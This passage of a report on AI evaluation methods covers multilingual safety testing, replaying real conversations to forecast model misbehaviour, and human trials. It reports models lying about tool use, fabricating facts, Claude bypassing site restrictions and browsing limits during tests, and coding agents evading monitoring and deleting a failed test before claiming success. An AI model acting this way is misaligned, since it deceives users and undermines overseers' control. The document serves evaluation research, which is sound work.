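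No single correction would work for every language, because the judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends validating a judge separately for each language and culture. Human verdicts are not perfect either. One person annotated all the Farsi chat replies, and some annotators in the exercise changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

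### Local norms about harm

The Singapore exercise started from local norms instead of translated prompts. Experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries, then wrote to the models as ordinary users would, without trying to trick them. One expert asked in English for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use, with a suitable name for each. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name (Kok Wei), the drunkard an Indian name (Siva) and the drug user a Malay name (Razif), which matches ethnic stereotypes in Singapore. A grader from another country could easily miss the stereotypes.

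The organisers gave the experts a list of nine kinds of bias that drew on BBQ, an American benchmark for social bias. The list lacked some of the experts' main concerns, so South Korea's team added physical appearance and India's added caste, which even a perfect Hindi translation of BBQ would not cover. In Vietnam, the experts were more worried about prejudice against the young than against the old.

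Annotators confirmed bias in 67.2% of the replies that participants flagged in regional languages and 49.2% of those flagged in English. Because these percentages cover only flagged replies, they do not show how often the models produce biased text in ordinary use. The difference may not be due to the models alone. IMDA acknowledges that participants may have found bias more easily in their own language. The graders also differed. People affiliated with IMDA scored the English replies, while an annotator from each country scored the replies in that country's language.

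Using native speakers as annotators doesn't guarantee that a test follows local norms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya annotated the Kiswahili replies in the chat exercise but did not choose the models or define the measures. Under the annotation guide, which Singapore had developed, the Cantonese annotator had to accept a reply that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning. The annotator thought the rule was questionable but followed it.

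### Whether a language can stand for a place

Article 10 of the EU AI Act refers to the geographical setting of use, which a list of languages represents poorly when countries share a language. French is an official language in 27 countries, and a model's score on a French-language test does not show whether it knows the tenancy law of any of them. The Singapore exercise tested Malay in both Malaysia and Singapore. Both teams put race, religion and social class at the top of their lists, but the stereotypes they described partly differed. Malaysians mentioned their country's racial quotas and the supposed wealth of people in Kuala Lumpur, while Singaporeans mentioned elite schools and foreign workers.

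A single language label can also hide variation within the language. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, though people may well write to a chatbot informally, and the annotator could not represent users of the closely related Dari and Tajik. People also mix languages, or use Latin letters for languages normally written in another script. The Frontier Model Forum lists both habits as ways to get past safety filters, but harmless users write this way too, and few people have tested models' safeguards on such text.

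A model may not even reply in the language of the prompt. When prompted in Cantonese, one of the two models answered half the prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The other answered 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. Neither model officially supported Cantonese, but people can still use a model in a language its maker does not support.

A more useful label would include the variety of the language, the country whose law applies and the community of users. The Canadian institute specified all three, which is how it noticed that the copyright prompt had become invalid. Evaluators could save work by testing general ability in French once, then adding a smaller set of questions on law and norms for each country. They would still need some tests that combine the two, because a model may do well on each separately but fail when a request is phrased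 in a local idiom.

### Newer models and missing languages

Recent models answer more questions about local facts correctly than their predecessors. On MSQA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 55.1% of questions correctly, up from 44.5% for GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered 50.4%, up from 39.0% for V3.2. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage of asking about local matters in the local language was clearer in the newest proprietary models. But these studies do not measure how the gap between English and Telugu has changed over time.

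The evidence on safety is older. The named models in the chat and cultural bias exercises date from 2024, so the results are limited evidence of how well current models refuse harmful requests in Japanese or Kiswahili. The problem seems to persist in products. A 2026 round of the Singapore exercise, with participants from 14 countries, tested AI applications for data leaks and found inadequate multilingual protections, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The cause could be the model or the filters that a company adds to its product, and each needs its own test because the remedies differ.

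AI models have never been safety-tested in most languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Kiswahili is the only language native to sub-Saharan Africa in either joint exercise, so neither includes Amharic, Hausa or Yoruba. In February 2026, AI companies signed commitments in New Delhi that recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

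Reweighting test results by current use would give very little influence to languages in which few people use AI so far. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A developer who waits for usage records before testing a language will have no test results for it when people first use the model in that language.

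## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can feed records of past conversations to a model they have not yet released and see how it replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls this deployment simulation. OpenAI used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, and later compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

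Developers can check a forecast of 25 hateful replies per 100,000 by later counting such replies in real conversations. Few benchmark scores can be checked this way. A score of 88% on an exam, for example, does not correspond to anything a developer can count in those conversations.

### How a replay works

The method has six steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details.
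2. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any they find to their list.
5. A language model grades every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
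6. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked for flights to Lisbon, the old model suggested three, and the user then asked whether the second included luggage. The replay keeps both of the user's messages and the list of flights, but replaces the old model's answer about luggage with one from the new model. If the new model claims to have checked the airline's website when it has not, the grader records a lie about tool use.

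In the reweighting formula, the sample supplies P (the mix of inputs in use) and the replies show h (the chance of failure on each input). The evaluator doesn't need weights because common requests are already common in the sample. The model also usually takes the conversations for ordinary use. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests.

However, the new model has to continue a conversation that its predecessor began, and Li and colleagues found that earlier replies can affect later ones. To avoid this, the researchers would have to simulate the user as well. They simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

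Comparing the forecast with the later measurement will also not reveal mistakes that the graders make consistently, because the same graders produce both. If they miss half of a model's lies each time, the forecast could match the measurement exactly even though the true rate of lying is twice as high as both.

### Four releases and two simpler forecasts

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results.

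Four releases allow three forecasts, since each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

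The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI built these tests to be difficult and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For each category, the researchers fitted a curve to the test scores and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to forecast the new model's rate. Three points are very few for fitting a curve, so this method was not an especially strong baseline.

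### Predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, a category of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. With the deception categories included, which the challenging prompts do not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

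The gap between 12 and 7 is less impressive than it first appears. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Three of the 13, one for each new model, concern extremism, a category in which no model had given an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts. Those prompts indicated no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

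### Predicting how often it would happen

The forecast rates were often close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

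A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both. The table gives the rates for seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
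|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers registered in advance a test of whether the simulation would forecast better than assuming unchanged rates, and it did not. The test scores a forecast by the probability it assigned to the counts that later occurred, which gives common behaviours more influence. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would normally count as support). Its gains on lies about tools and losses on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and most of the remaining shortfall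 came from calculator hacking.

The simulation came closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most to a decision about release. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a developer has to consider the good and bad forecasts together. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included a correct warning that lies about tools would triple, a false alarm about concealed uncertainty and no warning about emotional reliance. Assuming unchanged rates could not have produced any warnings.

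The simulation did better in the comparison with the challenging prompts, where its rates were closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones they completed before release, did not significantly beat either simpler method.

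### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. This behaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking, shows both the promise of the method and its worst failure. OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, according to a December 2025 company post that the forum user Jayjader quotes.

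When the researchers replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit flagged the habit, so a replay before release would have revealed it. Old conversations can therefore expose a fault that the old model did not have, because the new model writes the replies. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it does not show how often the audit would miss something rarer.

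The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. They assume that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find.

Knowing about calculator hacking did not help the researchers forecast it. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared when it was about to triple. They acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

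### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model will run. The researchers separated these causes by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 real replies from a new model. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, and replaying its predecessor's gives 8. The first replay used the same model and conversations as in real use, so apart from chance, the threefold gap between 30 and 10 must come from the environment. The gap between 10 and 8 comes from the change in conversations.

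For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. The researchers still need to test the fix with a new set of forecasts.

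Changes in people's conversations had a small effect here, but the effect may be larger when the new model is a bigger advance. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart and offered much the same kind of product, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence about a model with substantially new tools or abilities. In the image-generator experiment by Jahani and colleagues, by contrast, people's new prompts made a large difference.

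For the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions after release, so it does not prove that users changed. But it suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations, and that a forecast can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

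### Whose conversations the forecasts represent

The main study used ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, conversations with attached files, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex.

These exclusions remove much of the use that Article 10 of the EU AI Act is about. The maker of a hiring tool would normally send CVs to the model through the API, so the forecasts do not cover its product. The sample also leaves out law firms with Enterprise accounts and students who upload essays. People may choose temporary chats because the subject is sensitive, in which case the sample contains too few of the conversations where a bad reply could do the most harm.

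The method can also be used with products other than ChatGPT. The maker of the hiring tool could keep a sample of past applications, with permission, and replay them whenever the model maker releases an update. This would be simpler in one respect than replaying chatbot conversations, because applicants adapt their CVs to each new model more slowly than chatbot users change their questions. The toolmaker would still need graders for the mistakes that matter in hiring.

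### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Researchers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A product that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about ten such failures daily, and a single one could be serious if it helped someone plan an attack.

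The researchers suggest, as future work, that developers could replay a larger share of conversations on dangerous subjects and then weight the results down to match normal use. This would greatly reduce the computing needed, but only if the records contain relevant conversations, and they contain few requests for things that no earlier model could do. OpenAI therefore presents replay as an addition to red-teaming, which can create dangerous requests before users make them.

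### Public conversations as a substitute

The evidence on the accuracy of deployment simulation comes from OpenAI's researchers. Outside evaluators cannot repeat the main study because the conversations are private. OpenAI therefore holds the best evidence, and it also has the most to gain from a favourable result.

The main study also tested whether outsiders could replay WildChat instead of OpenAI's private data. WildChat contains about a million conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering volunteers free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts of how often each model would misbehave were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's recent private data. In comparisons of two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, while guessing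 would be right in 50%.

This is useful for roughly comparing risks but not for choosing between two models with similar risks. If an outsider forecasts 20 cases per 100,000 replies, the actual number could be about 8 or 49, and the error is sometimes much larger.

Two of the researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), extended the test to five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, they found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in ChatGPT, although the volunteers had written their messages long before that model existed.

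The forecasts were far worse for six categories that the researchers associate with agentic use, including lies about tools and false claims to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all eight deception categories, which must be a different kind of average, was only 3.6-fold. The forecasts were plausibly weaker here because many conversations in the WildChat sample were too short to give a model much opportunity to misreport a long task. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of only a greeting.

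Outsiders also lack the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders can read when they look for deception. Without it, the average error in the five-model test rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because graders can tell little from a confident reply about whether the model had doubts.

WildChat lets researchers put the same conversations to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those models, the rankings from the two tests were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97).

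The researchers are unsure why the two methods agree. Everyday chats might reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score might depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, which both methods detect. The researchers also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check does not rule out that bias.

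### Agents and live systems

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. Replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent may run hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on files, websites and accounts that have changed since. A faithful test would let the agent act on live systems, but an unreleased model could then delete someone's files or leak private data, the kind of harm the test is supposed to prevent.

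Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of this problem in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal but has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

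The suspension protects other people's websites but makes the tests less realistic. A test on an imitation of a government form cannot fully show what an agent would do with the real one, especially if the imitation lacks the errors and obstacles that led the agent to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a less drastic safeguard, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This records the model's attempt, but not what it would have done next.

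OpenAI's researchers tried simulating the tools instead. Before GPT-5.5's internal release, they took about 120,000 Codex sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. Whenever GPT-5.5 issued a command, another language model wrote the response that the tool would probably have returned. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also safely run some commands in the copied code.

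To test the realism, the researchers showed a third model the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without the extra resources, this judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. With all of the resources, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result shows only that this judge could not tell the endings apart. The agent might still misbehave more often in one than in the other. GPT-5.4 was both judge and simulator, so it may have missed flaws in its own simulations. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, which produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The researchers also forecast more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 in most categories, but their study does not compare this forecast with the model's behaviour after release.

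The simulator is also likely to be least reliable when the new model does something the old one didn't. If GPT-5.5 runs the same command as GPT-5.4 did, the simulator can copy the recorded response, but if GPT-5.5 tries a different way to get into a database, the simulator has to predict whether it would have worked. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, and OpenAI's employees may use agents differently from its customers.

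Handwritten tests of agents can also err in the other direction, by overstating how often agents make unsafe decisions in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests.

Outside evaluators have begun to collect records of agents at work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and from the evaluation organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These figures describe agents already in use. To forecast a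 new model's behaviour from the same sessions, an evaluator would also need the code as it stood at each point and a convincing imitation of the tools.

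## Trials that compare a model's score with what people achieve using it

A replayed conversation ends with the model's reply, so it cannot show whether the person understood the advice or acted on it. Of the four aspects of a setting in Article 10 of the EU AI Act, behaviour is the hardest to put into a fixed dataset, because people's actions depend partly on what the model has just told them. Researchers run trials with people to measure the effect of this behaviour.

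In the full design, researchers test the model alone on a task, give the same task to people who can use the model, and give it to a control group who work without it. They assign people to the two groups at random, so that any difference between the groups too large to be chance comes from access to the model. Comparing the model's score with its users' scores shows how much performance is lost when people use it, and comparing the users with the control group shows whether access helps. Users can score far below the model alone and still do better than they would have without it.

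Few studies of health chatbots observe what people do. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* covers ten studies of people assessing their symptoms or managing their own care. Those studies rely mostly on people's own reports of their views and habits.

### Medical scenarios in an Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial led by the University of Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. The researchers recruited participants online and balanced each group to resemble the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, written as though the participant had the symptoms, then said what kind of care they needed and which medical conditions led them to that choice.

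Three doctors drafted the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario, and participants got credit for naming any of them. The scenarios also included irrelevant facts about diet, lifestyle and medical history, so that participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot.

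Three groups each used one chatbot, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group in late 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | With a user: mentioned one in the conversation | Alone: chose the right care |
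|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with the control group, access to a chatbot made no detectable difference to the choice of care and made people less likely to identify what was wrong. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to a little under half of its responses.

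The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. It did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list of conditions was more likely to include a right one. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when they worked alone, some of their lead came from the length of those lists.

### Lost on the way in and on the way out

A little under half of the loss happened before the models gave their advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

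The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Newer models are also sensitive to wording. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes an experiment that gave six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, 60 medical cases in several formats. On the four clearest emergencies, the share of replies that failed to send the patient to an emergency department ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%, depending on the format. Everyday phrasing made the models' advice too relaxed when the description was sparse and too cautious when it contained objective signs of illness. A test with formal case notes could therefore overestimate or underestimate how cautious a model's advice would be in everyday use.

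The rest of the loss in the Oxford trial came after the model replied. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions users then named, 38.7% were right, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Laypeople may struggle to tell good medical advice from bad. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT's, Gemini's and Claude's answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. ChatGPT's more complete and accurate answers also tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. So few raters provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that a developer could raise a model's medical score without helping its users.

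Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted the problem. They took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with users' results on each scenario. The models mostly passed, but in several cases they scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they would not have shown which scenarios people would find hard. However, the test of correlation was weak because some conditions had very few questions, such as tinnitus, which had six.

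All three models in the trial are now old. A better model might ask about missing symptoms before it answers, but the trial cannot show how much that would help.

### Programmers with and without AI

Trials of software developers can use real work instead of invented cases. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

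The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both results are consistent with no effect.

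METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial left out much of the work in which AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Lower pay probably put off other developers. Task times were also hard to measure, because people who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken.

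Cheaper methods give higher figures that are harder to interpret. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings for the seven people ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the benefit. In a METR (2026) survey, workers thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

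### Code that passes its tests but fails review

A benchmark can also overstate a model's usefulness because people in real workplaces check more than the benchmark does. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, runs automated tests on the model's code. Maintainers of the software projects its bugs come from read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the software.

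METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. They did not know who had written each change. METR scored models relative to this 68% rate, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

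Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, some for untidy code or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking something else or not fixing the bug. When the first trial found that AI slowed developers down, the best models could already complete 40–52% of the benchmark's issues. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising given the reviews.

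The agents had only one attempt, but a human contributor can revise a change after feedback. METR therefore does not treat the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models could do, and it still considers the benchmark useful for comparing them. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now.

Automated tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects may do this because they were written to check one particular change. METR looked for such mistakes in 27 issues from SWE-bench Verified and found one. But people had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests, so the problem could be more common in others.

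### Biology questions and biology laboratories

Two biology trials with models from around mid-2025 help show when a model's good score means that people using it also do well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models.

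The models' strong benchmark scores correctly predicted that people would do much better with the models than without them. This was easy to predict because the participants were working on the benchmarks themselves. Even then, the models alone often scored higher than the people who used them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use models chosen for their results on biology benchmarks. Four of the 77 with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

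The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible both with no benefit and with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

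The models could give participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for another task they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants with and without access to models both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, those with access came to see the models as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that models would have helped.

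Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The two trials suggest that such a score predicts how well people answer similar questions with the model's help, but is a much weaker guide to whether they can do the physical laboratory work. The trials also differed in their participants, tasks and length, so the laboratory setting may not fully explain the difference in results.

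### How well the trials represent use

A trial needs external validity as much as a benchmark does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends specifying the people, task, kind of AI access, comparison and period when stating each finding. Stated this way, the Oxford trial's finding is roughly that access to one of three chatbots, compared with participants' usual sources, lowered the odds of naming a relevant condition among UK adults recruited online who judged written scenarios in late 2024.

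The participants in this trial were not ill. They were paid £2.25 each and learned their symptoms from a written description. A sick person knows how the pain feels but may be frightened, so real patients could do better or worse. Records of people using medical chatbots can help settle this, but they lack a control group.

Researchers can sometimes correct for unrepresentative volunteers by reweighting the results, as evaluators do with test questions. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI helps people find faults in code. If the AI helps beginners most, and students volunteer more readily than senior engineers, the trial will exaggerate the benefit to the profession. In a simulation with a known effect, the uncorrected estimate was far too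 high. Weighting each level of experience by its share of the profession recovered the correct effect.

The correction has the same limits as reweighting a benchmark. In METR's second trial, for example, no weight can represent developers who will not work without AI.

Trials are also slow. Bean and colleagues published their results about 16 months after they finished collecting data. AI companies launched four leading models while the laboratory trial was running. In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the trial's cost is not unusual. But a developer can rerun a benchmark on a new model in the days before release, whereas a new trial takes weeks.

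Righetti therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do with a model, and using benchmarks alone for models released in between. This is sensible as long as a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. It would not help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company cannot withdraw them.

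Most biology trials are too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies that include some with 8, 10 and 30 participants. Even the laboratory trial was small for such a rare outcome, which 6.6% of the control group achieved. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual significance threshold (p < 0.05), and about 540 at the stricter threshold that the guidelines recommend for new claims (p < 0.005).

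*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, argues that such studies should not aim for statistical power. It contends that regulators do not yet need a single yes-or-no answer and that a detailed description of where AI helped is more useful to them. This is a good reason to record everything participants do, but a company still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model.

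Control groups can also use AI without permission. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that participants may come across AI in search results or use a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the laptops and network they provided, but four people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally to study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

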